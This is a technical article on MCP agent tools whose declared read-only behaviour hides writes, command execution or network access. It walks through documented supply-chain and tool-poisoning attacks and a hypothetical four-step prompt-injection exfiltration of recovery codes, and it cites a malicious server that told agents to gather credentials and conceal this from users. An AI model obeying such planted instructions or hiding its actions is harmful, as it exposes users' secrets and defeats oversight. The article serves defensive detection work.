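# Action-class escalation in AI agent tools: detecting a read-only tool that begins to write, run commands or reach the network

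## What is an action class, and who declares it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The model itself only produces text, so it needs tools to affect anything else. A tool is a function that a surrounding program runs when the model requests it, such as one that looks up the weather or opens a file. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their use of tools, because a tool can write files, commit code or call an outside service and so change the state of the world.

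Many tools come with a short declaration of the kind of action they take, such as only reading. Action-class escalation occurs when a tool acts outside its declaration, for example when a tool declared read-only writes, starts a program or contacts another machine. A person who approved the call because the tool "only reads" did not approve what the tool did.

Most of the evidence on this subject concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits.

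### One call, from tools/list to tools/call

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client is the program that runs the agent and calls tools, such as a chat application or a code editor. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's computer or in a remote data centre. All messages between them follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a plain text format in which a request names an operation and the reply carries the request's identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

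Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page in the specification of 28 July 2026, gives an example of a tool call. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of tool definitions. The definition of one tool, `get_weather`, includes a title, a one-line description and an input schema that requires one text value, the location. The client shows the definitions to the model. When the user asks about New York, the model picks `get_weather` and fills in the location, and the client sends a `tools/call` request with that name and argument. The server runs its code and returns a line of text (72°F, partly cloudy) with a flag indicating that no error occurred. The client then passes the text to the model.

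The reply contains the tool's output but doesn't show how the server produced it. If the code behind `get_weather` also wrote a file to disk or sent the location to an advertiser, the client could receive the same 72°F. In the July 2026 release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, so each request is self-contained and any running copy of the server can answer it. Two calls a minute apart may reach different machines, and the client can't tell from the messages whether both ran the same code.

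The declaration comes from whoever wrote the server. The client receives it, the model reads it, and the user may see some of it, but nothing in the exchange checks it against the code.

### The four action classes

An action class is the kind of effect that a tool call has. Four classes are enough for the evidence discussed here.

| Action class | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| read | returns information and leaves the data as it was | opening a file and returning its text |
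| write | creates, changes or deletes data | deleting a file |
| execute | starts a program or a shell | running a project's test suite |
| network | contacts another machine | fetching a forecast from a weather service |

One call can fall into several classes. For example, a tool that runs the version-control program Git to publish code is reading files, executing a program and using the network.

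A tool's declared class, D, is the set of action classes stated in its published definition. Its observed class, O, is the set of action classes found in the recorded effects of its calls. Escalation has occurred when O contains an action class that is not in D, or O ⊈ D. A tool that uses only some of its declared action classes has not escalated and should not raise an alarm.

The classes are most naturally defined from the point of view of the machine that runs the tool's code. The client's message to a remote MCP server doesn't count as a network effect of the tool; otherwise every tool on such a server would have one. A request that makes a remote service change a record is harder to classify, because it is both a write and a network contact, but an observer on the tool's machine sees only the outgoing connection.

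### What the four hints declare

Since its revision of March 2025, MCP has allowed a tool definition to include tool annotations, an optional group of fields that describe behaviour. An invented tool for searching a user's notes might have this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "search_notes",
  "description": "Find notes that contain a phrase",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "phrase": { "type": "string" } }
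  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
}
```

The annotations consist of a display title and four yes-or-no values. The Model Context Protocol's schema, the formal list of its message types, defines the meaning and default of each value.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Meaning when false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool leaves its environment unmodified | the tool may modify it | false |
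| `destructiveHint` | changes may destroy existing data | changes only add | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments changes nothing further | a repeat may have a further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool may deal with an open range of outside entities, as a web search does | its domain is closed, as a memory tool's is | true |

By default, a tool without annotations is treated as one that may modify its environment, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches external systems. Because each default is the less safe value, a server can make a tool look safer only by setting a field, not by leaving one out. None of the sample tools on the specification's tools page has annotations, so a client that applied the defaults strictly would have to treat `calculate_sum`, which adds two numbers, as a tool that may destroy data.

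Only two of the hints affect the declared class:

| `readOnlyHint` | `openWorldHint` | Declared class |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | {read} |
| true | true or absent | {read, network} |
| false or absent | false | {read, write, execute} |
| false or absent | true or absent | {read, write, execute, network} |

The other two hints, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint`, subdivide writing. The schema gives them meaning only for tools that are not read-only, and neither adds or removes an action class. A tool that declares purely additive changes and then deletes a file has broken its declaration but stayed within the write class.

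This translation is a working rule, and it fits loosely in places. The fit is worst for execution, because no hint covers starting a program. For a tool that may modify its environment, it is cautious to include execute, since the definition can't rule it out. For a read-only tool, the table leaves execute out, which is stricter than the schema. If such a tool started a program that only lists old versions of a file and modified nothing, its `readOnlyHint` would still be literally true, but the table would count this as an escalation from {read}. The table is stricter because once a tool can start programs, what it does depends on which program it starts.

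`openWorldHint` also matches the network class only loosely. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge in a blog post that what counts as "external" depends on the deployment, since the boundary is the company's network for one server and the computer it runs on for another. For example, the author of a tool that queries a company database on another machine would consider it closed-world, even though anyone monitoring its connections would see it use the network.

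Annotations also apply to a whole tool, while effects vary from call to call. The specification's sample tool `execute_sql` accepts any database query as text, so one call can read a table and the next can delete it. An accurate definition has to cover the worst query the tool will accept, which makes the declared class too broad for most calls. The free-text description can be more exact than the hints, and it is the only part of the definition where an author can disclose that a tool starts programs. But a person or a model has to interpret the description before software can compare it with a record of effects.

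### Finer schemes

A four-class scheme places correcting a typo close to making a wire transfer. In a working draft for banks and their supervisors, Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes, graded mainly by how far an action can be undone. The scale starts with retrieving and analysing data, then moves through drafts, internal notes and merged code to payments and regulatory filings, which are irreversible. It ends with changing permissions and creating further agents, because these actions expand what the agent can do next.

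Who declares the classes also differs. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, the institution that deploys an agent states which classes are permitted and which are prohibited, and its claim fails if the agent's access rights allow anything outside the permitted set. In one of their examples, the policy specifies read-only access but the credential in use allows writing. That mismatch is visible in the configuration before any tool runs.

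Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, doubt that a single scale of reversibility is enough. They describe operations along five dimensions: whether a repeat is harmless, whether an inverse exists, when the effect becomes visible outside, whether the result is predictable, and whether the order of two operations matters. For example, increments to a counter can run in any order, but repeating one gives the wrong total. Deleting a record twice is harmless, but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after other operations on that record.

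Both schemes are better than the four classes for deciding how much harm a call could do, but they are harder to check from outside. An operating system can record a file write, a new process or a new connection, but a payment and an edited support ticket may each appear on the tool's machine as one encrypted connection. Finer labels can also be declared falsely, just as coarse ones can, and Trofimov and Novikov explicitly leave tools with false declarations outside their model.

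### Why the protocol calls them hints

The problem came up when the annotations were first proposed. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title, and especially those that describe how the tool operates.

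Their objection is strongest against `readOnlyHint`. Its main use is in deciding whether to skip a confirmation, which is sensible only if the label is accurate. A malicious server would set it to `true`, so a client learns very little from it when the server is unknown. An admission of danger is more credible, because a server has little to gain by falsely declaring that it destroys data.

In the same post, the maintainers describe the compromise the project settled on. Every field is a hint, clients treat hints as untrusted by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the July 2026 specification and the current draft all contain the sentence "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Under the schema, clients should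 also never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The page on tools provides no test for which servers deserve trust.

The maintainers now distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. They hold that a field that is useful only if it is true amounts to a request for a contract. By that standard, `readOnlyHint` fits poorly as a hint. It is useful when the client already trusts the server, for example when one company runs both. Otherwise, as the maintainers say, a server can claim to be read-only and still delete the user's files.

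The objection applies to acting on a label before a call, but even an untrustworthy label can be tested after the call. The declared label for `search_notes` is {read}, so a single recorded connection to an outside host would contradict it.

### False labels, changed tools and misused tools

Suppose `search_notes` has copied every matching note to an outside host since its release, which means its label was always false. Its calls all look alike, so comparing them with earlier calls would not reveal the copying. Only comparing them with the tool's declaration would.

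Suppose instead that the tool only reads for three months, then starts sending notes out after a server update. Its definition may be the same, word for word. The new connection now falls outside both the declared class, {read}, and the baseline, which is the record of the tool's earlier effects. The baseline matters more for a tool without annotations, because its declared class covers everything and no effect can fall outside it.

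An agent can also misuse a correctly labelled tool, which is a different problem from escalation. For example, a tool named `delete_file`, labelled destructive, deletes the wrong folder because the model misunderstood its task or followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page. The Model Context Protocol maintainers mention a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the local machine. The code-running tool ran code, as its definition allowed. Comparing declared and observed class doesn't detect such misuse, because the two agree. The remedies lie in how the client handles untrusted text and when it asks for approval.

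Misuse by the agent is harder to distinguish from a false label when a tool accepts free-form commands. If `execute_sql` is labeled as able to write and the agent sends a query that deletes a table, the agent has misused a correctly labeled tool. But if the tool is labeled read-only and still runs that query, the label is false, regardless of who wrote the query.

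## How does a read-only tool come to write, run commands or reach the network?

Security researchers usually classify this problem as a "rug pull", a change to a tool's definition or behaviour after the user has approved it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists rug pulls as a single entry among 38 threats to MCP systems. *MCP rug pull*, a reference page from PolicyLayer, a company that sells access controls for MCP, distinguishes servers that change their tool definitions from servers that change only their behaviour.

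For detection a finer division is more useful, because a tool can also exceed its declaration when nobody has altered anything. Five routes lead there, and they differ in what changes:

- nothing, because the label was false from the start
- the tool's definition
- the code behind an unchanged definition
- the arguments of a call
- the conditions under which the code runs, such as the date, the number of earlier calls or settings that the program loads from elsewhere

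### A label that was false from the start

Straiker, a security company, found a hostile copy of an MCP server that connects AI assistants to health data from the Oura Ring, a wearable sensor. The attackers cloned the genuine server and set up fake GitHub accounts to make the copy look popular. The copy was harmful from the day a user installed it, and it delivered StealC, a program that steals browser passwords, developer credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

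A malicious author can also tell the truth. Guy Korolevski of the software company JFrog found three malicious MCP servers on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, with about 1,600 downloads between them. As Korolevski (2025), in *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*, describes, each offered a tool for running commands. Before the server started, each also opened a reverse shell, which is a command line on the victim's machine that an attacker operates over the network. The README file, in Chinese, disclosed both the command running and the automatic connection to a set address. Korolevski suspects that the attacker was open about it as a cover. Measured against the README, these packages never escalated, although they gave a stranger control of the machine. (An MCP client doesn't receive the README, so a user who looked only at the tool definition could have missed the disclosure.)

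### A changed definition

A server can return a different definition each time the client requests its list of tools, and the new definition may be accurate. Suppose the author of `search_notes` adds a way to edit notes and sets `readOnlyHint` to false in the same release. Let D₀ be the declared class that the user approved, {read}, and D₁ the new declared class, which includes write. The tool's observed class fits within D₁ but not D₀. A monitor that checks only the current definition will not flag the tool, even though the user never approved one that edits notes.

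A dishonest author can exploit the same gap by deleting the annotations, because no effect can then fall outside the declared class. The usual remedy is pinning, which stores a hash of the approved definition.

In the best-known attack on tool definitions, the altered tool has no new effect of its own. Invariant Labs, a security company, published a demonstration of it in April 2025, which PolicyLayer recounts. An attacker's server offered a harmless "fact of the day" tool. On its second launch, the server replaced the tool's description with instructions that steered the agent into using a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server to forward the user's chat history to the attacker's phone number. The WhatsApp tool sent messages, as intended, and the fact tool only had to supply text. Comparing declared and observed classes would therefore have passed both tools, but comparing the old and new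 descriptions would have exposed the attack immediately.

### New code behind the same definition

Postmark, an email-sending service for companies, publishes the source code of an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company copied that code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, counted 15 clean releases before the developer added a line in release 1.0.16 that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to his own address. Postmark confirmed that the package was counterfeit and that it had never published its own server on npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of harmful packages, also dates the change to 1.0.16.

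The length of the clean run is less certain. Koi described a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, with 1,500 downloads a week, and warned that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package had 1,643 downloads in total, and that the developer uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the clean run lasted two days, and users were probably trusting the Postmark name more than the tool's record. Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day is also uncertain, because it assumes that a fifth of one week's downloads were in active use, each at a separate organisation.

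A class check would have passed this package. Its tool sent email, which means creating a message and contacting another machine, so its class included write and network from the first release. A blind copy only adds a recipient to a message the tool is already sending, so the observed class was the same before and after 1.0.16. To catch the theft, someone had to compare recipients or compare the code of the two releases.

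Five days after that report, Koi described a second package, `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, whose tool runs commands on the user's machine. Its author published a working version on 6 September 2025 and a malicious update on 30 September. The update opened one reverse shell when the user installed the package and another when the server started. Here the effects did change, because the package still ran programs but now also held a connection to an outside machine. Even this step from execute to network is debatable, since a tool that runs any command can reach the network whenever the command does, and a careful declaration would already have included network.

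A server's code can change without its developer editing it. Most programs rely on packages that other people maintain, called dependencies, and a launcher may fetch the newest version of each one every time the program starts. *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, by an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, describes such a case from March 2026. The company's own MCP server used litellm, a package for calling language models, without requiring a specific version. When the engineer's code editor loaded the server, the launcher downloaded a release of litellm that attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. His machine froze with about 11,000 processes running, while the editor requested network access.

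A bug in the malware caused the flood of processes. The attackers had planted a file that Python runs every time it starts, and that file started another copy of Python, which ran the file again. Without this bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the code collected passwords, cloud credentials and private keys, encrypted them, sent them to an outside address, and tried to install a permanent backdoor. FutureSearch reports minimal damage to itself and no leak of user data.

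All of this happened as the server started, before the agent had called any tool. Malicious code also ran before any tool call in some packages hit by npm worms, malicious programs that spread from package to package. TrustedSec's *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem* lists compromised releases of two MCP servers, `mcp-echarts` and `mcp-mermaid`, in an attack whose code ran at installation. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) records that an earlier worm reached the official MCP server of Postman, a company that makes software for testing web services. In *Root Cause Analysis*, Postman's own account, Chehab reports that 17 Postman packages were hijacked and were available for about six hours on 24 November 2025. A monitor that starts recording at the first tool call will miss code that runs at installation or start-up.

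### Approval tied to a name

Changed code does the most damage when an old approval still covers it. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had this flaw until July 2025. A project in Cursor can contain a settings file that lists MCP servers, each with a name, a command that starts it and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor then attached the approval to the entry's name and did not check whether the command had changed. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public register of software vulnerabilities.)

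Their demonstration needed an attacker who could edit a shared project. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a line of text, and waits for a colleague to approve it. The attacker then replaces the command with one that opens a reverse shell. The colleague's editor runs the new command without a prompt, and again every time the project opens. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. Tenable, another security company, states that nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

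Comparing tool definitions would not have helped. A command that only prints text offers no tools, so the user had approved only an entry in a settings file. In Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval*, one small scanner's developer acknowledges that it misses the swap because it compares tool descriptions with a saved copy but never reads the command that starts the server.

### Arguments that the author did not foresee

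Some tools labeled read-only only read on ordinary requests, but write, run commands or reach the network on an unusual one. The label is false even though the author hasn't lied and the code hasn't changed, because it applies to every call.

Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, offered a tool that let an agent run any query that only read data. The server enforced this limit by running each query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL refuses every change until the transaction ends. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports that the software between the server and the database accepted several statements in one query, so a crafted query could end the transaction early and then change or delete data. Programmers call this kind of flaw SQL injection.

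The repaired server sends each query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one statement. It also closes the database connection after each call. Before the repair, calls shared connections, so a setting changed in one call could carry over to the next, even one from a different user. Datadog showed that an attacker could use this to make other users' queries fail.

The flaw was present from the first release on 19 November 2024, and an independent researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog reported it again in April 2025. Anthropic fixed the source code on 29 May but archived the server without publishing a repaired package. In August users were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week. Datadog describes no attack that exploited the flaw. The server predates tool annotations, so at first its author could have declared it read-only only in words.

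The reference server for Git had a comparable flaw. Its `git_diff` tool shows the differences between two versions of a project, but the server passed one of the tool's arguments to Git without checking it. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, showed that Git would treat certain values as options instead of version names. One such option makes Git save its output to a file, so the tool could overwrite any file that the user could change. This argument injection flaw is listed as CVE-2025-68144. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the fix rejects values that look like options and confirms that the rest refer to something that exists in the project's history.

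Cyata first reported related weaknesses in the same server in June 2025, but Anthropic did not initially accept that report. Cyata reported the overwriting flaw in July, and it was fixed on 17 December.

Other database servers have failed similarly. OSV describes one that checked whether a query began with the word for reading data, though further statements could follow in the same text. In September 2026, Amazon Web Services disclosed a more serious case in *CVE-2026-87911* (2026). A crafted statement could bypass the read-only check in its PostgreSQL server and run operating-system commands, a step from read to execute. Rapid7 notes that the flaw applied in the server's default read-only mode. An attacker without access to the agent could exploit it by putting the statement into content that the agent would process. The commands ran on the database host, so a monitor on the machine running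 the MCP server might have recorded only an ordinary database connection.

In each of these database servers, a program was meant to keep access read-only by controlling the text of a query or what surrounded it, but the server's database account had permission to do more than read. AWS recommends giving the server an account with minimal permissions, so that the database itself rejects anything beyond them.

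### Conditions that switch the behaviour on

A tool can also contain the code for its later behaviour from the start, inactive until a trigger sets it off. PolicyLayer's list of possible triggers includes a call counter, a date, a particular argument and a signal from the attacker's server. The code on the user's machine is the same before and after the trigger, so the package's hash does not change.

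*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for Pillar Security, describes a campaign that used an MCP server called `productivity-suite` with two tools, one that formats text and one that summarises it. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, began to return different tool descriptions and prompts. These told the agent to look for private keys, cloud credentials and command history and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried each tool once would have seen only harmless text.

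The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests (proposed changes to someone else's project on GitHub). One account submitted 23 to unrelated projects within 74 minutes on 10 August 2026. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's settings, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's own machine, and two were directory listings. When Fogel reviewed them, no project had merged any through GitHub's usual mechanism, and he names no victim.

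No tool changed its action class, according to the evidence in Fogel's report. He does not report that either text tool wrote a file, started a program or contacted another machine. The theft depended on the agent using its other tools to read the credentials, and a file reader that reads a private key is still only reading. This conclusion is not certain, because Fogel doesn't describe what the hidden script does, and the server's public code includes optional telemetry, automatic reports to the operator that could be sent at a client's first call and when the trigger fired. If the operator had switched telemetry on, calling a text formatter would have caused network contact on the operator's machine, where no user could observe it.

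Files written by one tool can also change what another tool does. Cyata found that an agent with both the Git server and a tool for writing files could run an attacker's program. Each Git project has a settings file, which can tell Git to start a program at certain steps. Once an attacker's settings were in place, an ordinary call to `git_add`, which marks a file for inclusion in the next saved version, would start the program, and the call's arguments would have looked normal.

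### Innocent causes

The PostgreSQL and Git flaws were honest mistakes, and ordinary maintenance can produce the same mismatch. The following examples are reasoning about how software is normally built, not documented incidents. Take `search_notes` again, labelled as read-only and closed to the outside world:

- New feature: the author adds an option to save search results as a file and forgets to update `readOnlyHint`.
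- Telemetry: the author adds a library that reports crashes, and a failed search now contacts the library's maker.
- Caching: to speed up repeated searches, the tool stores an index on disk. The user's notes are untouched, but an operating system records a file write all the same.
- Stale documentation: the description still refers to notes on the user's computer, although the company moved them to a remote service a year ago.

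Caching is the hardest of these cases to judge. A strict reader of the schema would count the index as a modification of the tool's environment, but many authors would not, because nothing the user cares about has changed. A monitor needs a rule for cache files, or it will raise an alarm every time a tool writes one.

FutureSearch points out that common launchers download a server's dependencies automatically, so even a benign server may contact a package registry and write files before its first call. Settings also change for legitimate reasons. Charikov and colleagues note that changes to approved configurations are common when several developers share a project. A single new connection or file is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the destination, the data sent and the timing are much more informative.

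### How many cases show a real step from read to write?

None of the incidents described here is a confirmed real-world case of a tool that at first only read and then began to write during its calls. Two cases, the PostgreSQL and Git servers, show a clear step from read to write, and both are demonstrations by researchers. The AWS flaw, which the vendor disclosed, is a step from read to execute. In no documented case did a read-only tool accidentally change a user's data without an attack.

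The real attacks fall outside the count for different reasons. The Postmark copy could write from the beginning, and the command-running package could already execute commands before it began to reach the network. The Oura copy was hostile from its first release. The poisoned litellm release stole data and tried to install a backdoor, but it acted when the server started, and FutureSearch doesn't state how the server had labelled its tools.

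PolicyLayer searched more broadly for rug pulls against production MCP systems and, as of 19 April 2026, had found no confirmed case with a named victim. It excluded the Postmark package, reasoning that the package was malicious when first installed. That exclusion is questionable, because anyone who updated from version 1.0.15 had first installed a clean version.

A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because few people record what a tool labelled read-only does to their files, and the FutureSearch engineer noticed the attack only because the malware was badly written. Still, the figures suggest that attackers have so far had little need to turn a reading tool into a writing one, because they could take over tools that already had the access they wanted, or run their code before any tool call.

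### The evidence each route leaves

The evidence a user can collect depends on where the server runs. If it runs locally, the user can keep the package files and record new processes, file writes and network connections. On a remote server, changes in code or conditions may leave no evidence on the user's side.

| What changes | Evidence | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (false label) | effects outside the declared class from the first call onwards | comparison with the tool's earlier calls |
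| the definition | a difference between the approved definition and the current one | comparison of classes, if the new text only steers the agent |
| the code | a new package version, file hash or start command; sometimes a new kind of effect | comparison of definitions; comparison of classes, if the old class already covers the new effect |
| the arguments | an unusual argument in the call log, next to an effect that other calls lack | hashes of the definition and code; tests with ordinary arguments |
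| the conditions | effects or definitions that change after a date, a number of calls or a change in settings, while the code stays the same | short trials; hashes of the code |

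## Why does a false read-only label matter more when an agent makes the call?

The web had this problem long before agents did. Browsers request pages through HTTP, a protocol in which every request carries a method that declares the kind of action. GET fetches a page, while POST typically submits something, such as an order. The HTTP standard defines GET as "safe", or essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. The definition is meant to let software that follows links on its own, such as a search engine's crawler, identify which requests it can make without doing harm.

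As with `readOnlyHint`, whoever builds the service decides whether the declaration is true. A site's owner can attach any code to a GET link, including code that deletes a record. Under the HTTP standard in force in 2005, GET only "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve. The current version requires owners to disable an unsafe action when a request arrives by a safe method such as GET.

### Google Web Accelerator, May 2005

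On 4 May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. A day later some users of Backpack, a new organiser from the software company 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. The company's blog post, Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), attributes this to Backpack's "delete" links, which were GET links that the accelerator followed like any others. Each link had a confirmation pop-up, but it ran only when someone clicked in the browser, and the accelerator requested the address directly.

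Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reports that 37signals also traced deleted accounts to the accelerator and blocked it within 30 minutes of finding the cause. Google had relied on the standard and taken one precaution. Deaton (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, quotes Google's explanation that the accelerator fetched only links that should have no side effects, and in practice skipped encrypted pages and addresses containing a question mark. A delete link without a question mark got past that rule.

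The mechanism is well supported, although Google didn't confirm any particular deletion to Hicks. Gruber (2005) repeated the diagnosis the same day, but he was quoting 37signals and adds no independent evidence. Marissa Mayer of Google first told Hicks that most of the reports she had seen appeared unsubstantiated, then acknowledged that the assumption about question marks might be wrong. One reader of the 37signals post tested his own delete links and lost nothing, while another reported that the accelerator had deleted sales leads from his company's database. Hicks also quotes a programmer whose web mail kept logging him out, apparently because the accelerator followed the "sign out" link.

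People immediately argued about who was at fault. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that a deletion should technically use a button instead of a link. In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, the programmer Simon Willison (2005) answered people who quoted the standard by pointing to the separate document that defines "SHOULD NOT". David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued that many developers had treated the phrase as advice and felt free to ignore it on pages behind a login, where a human had always been in control.

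His argument explains why the false label had done so little harm before. A person reads the word "delete" and answers the question that follows, whichever method the link uses. The accelerator ignored the word and the question and acted on the method.

### What clients do with `readOnlyHint`

An MCP client can use `readOnlyHint` to pick out the calls that need no confirmation, much as the accelerator used GET. But the Model Context Protocol maintainers report that most clients treat the user's decision to install a server as proof of trust and draw no further distinctions.

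ChatGPT's developer mode lets users connect MCP servers of their choice. According to OpenAI's *Developer mode*, ChatGPT by default asks for confirmation before write actions, respects `readOnlyHint`, and treats any tool without the hint as a write action. Users can inspect a call's full input and let ChatGPT remember their answer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode* reports that a remembered answer lasts for one conversation. Under these defaults, a server's author can remove a tool's confirmation prompt by adding one field to its definition. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* tells administrators to watch for malicious MCP servers that try to extract information.

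Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a blog post from outside OpenAI, describes finer distinctions in Codex CLI, the company's command-line coding agent. Under permissive settings, a tool with `readOnlyHint` set to true can run without approval. A tool labeled destructive always needs approval, even if it is also labeled read-only. Users can also block all of an app's destructive tools. Vaughan warns that a write tool with a false read-only label bypasses both the approval prompt and the block.

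Codex can also remember an approval for the rest of a session. Vaughan explains that it records the approval by server, connector and tool name. If the record holds nothing else, a tool whose definition changed mid-session would keep its approval. This would be similar to the flaw in Cursor, but would last only until the session ended.

Vaughan contrasts this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose automatic mode uses a second model to assess an action's risk instead of relying only on the hints. He bases this on other people's comparisons of the products, which are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own guide. A second model may flag a suspicious argument, but it assesses the call before the tool runs.

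These rules also give honest authors a reason to choose "read-only" when they aren't sure whether a cache file counts as a modification. A tool without annotations can trigger a prompt every time the agent calls it, and Vaughan advises authors to annotate their tools because constant prompts tire users.

### Many calls, the user's permissions and one line of text

Once the prompt is gone, a rare fault becomes likely over a long unattended task because the agent makes so many calls. In a hypothetical case, a tool labelled read-only changes data on one call in 500 because of an argument its author didn't foresee. A person who runs it five times has about a 1% chance of hitting the fault, while an agent that runs it 500 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰), if the calls are independent. An attacker who can choose the argument can trigger the fault with a single call.

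The tool also acts with the user's permissions. A local MCP server normally runs under the account of the person who started it, so it can change whatever that person can, unless something restricts it. The accelerator had the user's access too, because it ran alongside the browser, so a password on the site didn't keep it out.

An agent is also less likely to notice the damage. 37signals learned of the deletions because people went looking for their pages, but an agent sees only the text that a tool returns. If `search_notes` also deleted a file, the agent would move on to its next step, and the user might discover the loss days later with nothing to connect it to the search.

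An ordinary script may also run often, with full permissions and without anyone watching the disk, but a programmer decides its calls in advance and can test them. A model chooses the tool and the arguments as it works, based partly on the tool's own description, and an attacker can influence both choices by planting text where the model will read it.

### One tool completes the lethal trifecta

The harm from a false label also depends on the other tools in the session. In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. As the Model Context Protocol maintainers explain, language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. If an agent has all three capabilities, one planted message can make it look up private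 data and send that data out.

Consider an invented session with three tools, each labelled read-only and closed to the outside world.

| Tool | What it does | Part of the trifecta |
|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | finds phrases in the user's notes | private data |
| `read_mail` | opens messages already stored on the computer | untrusted content |
| `check_links` | reports web addresses that are badly formed | none |

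An attacker can email instructions to the user, and the agent may obey them, but these tools give it no way to send anything out. Then the author of `check_links` improves the tool, so that it visits each address to see whether the page still exists. The labels stay as they were. An attack can now succeed in four steps:

1. The agent opens an email that tells it to find the user's recovery codes and check a link.
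2. It searches the notes for "recovery code" and receives the codes.
3. It adds the codes to the end of an address on the attacker's server, as the email instructed, and passes the address to `check_links`.
4. The tool visits the address, and the attacker reads the codes in the server's log. The agent receives a line of text reporting that the link works.

None of the tools' developers was malicious, and `readOnlyHint` is arguably still true of all three tools, but `openWorldHint` is inaccurate for `check_links`. The maintainers suggest that a client could block open-world tools once a session has touched private data. A client following that rule would still allow this call, because `check_links` still declares a closed domain. A record of the tool's connections would contradict that declaration.

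The label on `search_notes` stays accurate, but calling the tool becomes riskier because a different tool changed. A client can't work out this risk from the four hints alone because, as Vaughan points out, none of them marks a tool that reads private data or returns untrusted text. Proposals to add fields for these properties were still open in April 2026, and a server could fill those in falsely too.

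### Why writing is a change of kind

Security tests of agents usually record only whether an attack succeeded. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) grades the worst action the agent took by whether anyone can undo it, whether it reaches beyond the user's own data, and whether it gives somebody new access.

| Level | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | no harmful effect | the agent does only the user's task |
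| L1 | a control blocked the harmful action | the tool was unavailable |
| L2 | reversible, affects only the user | creating a draft |
| L3 | irreversible, affects only the user | deleting a file that has no backup |
| L4 | reaches another party, an outside address or shared data | emailing an outsider |
| L5 | expands privilege | sharing a file, which grants lasting access |
| L6 | a chain of harmful actions of rising severity | sending data out, then deleting the sent message |

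Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, calendar and cloud-drive tools. Of the 24 tools, 14 only read and are always rated L0. The other ten can reach levels from L2 to L5. An agent with only the 14 reading tools stays at L0 on this scale, however many files it opens and whatever an attacker tells it. If one of those tools starts to write, harm at L2 or above becomes possible.

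The floor at L0 is an assumption, though, and holds only if the labels are accurate. The grading program combines each call's arguments with a table of tool effects that Owiredu-Ashley prepared in advance. If a tool listed as read-only secretly deleted a file, the program would still assign L0. It would also assign L0 to `check_links` for sending out the recovery codes, although the scale defines calls to outside addresses as L4.

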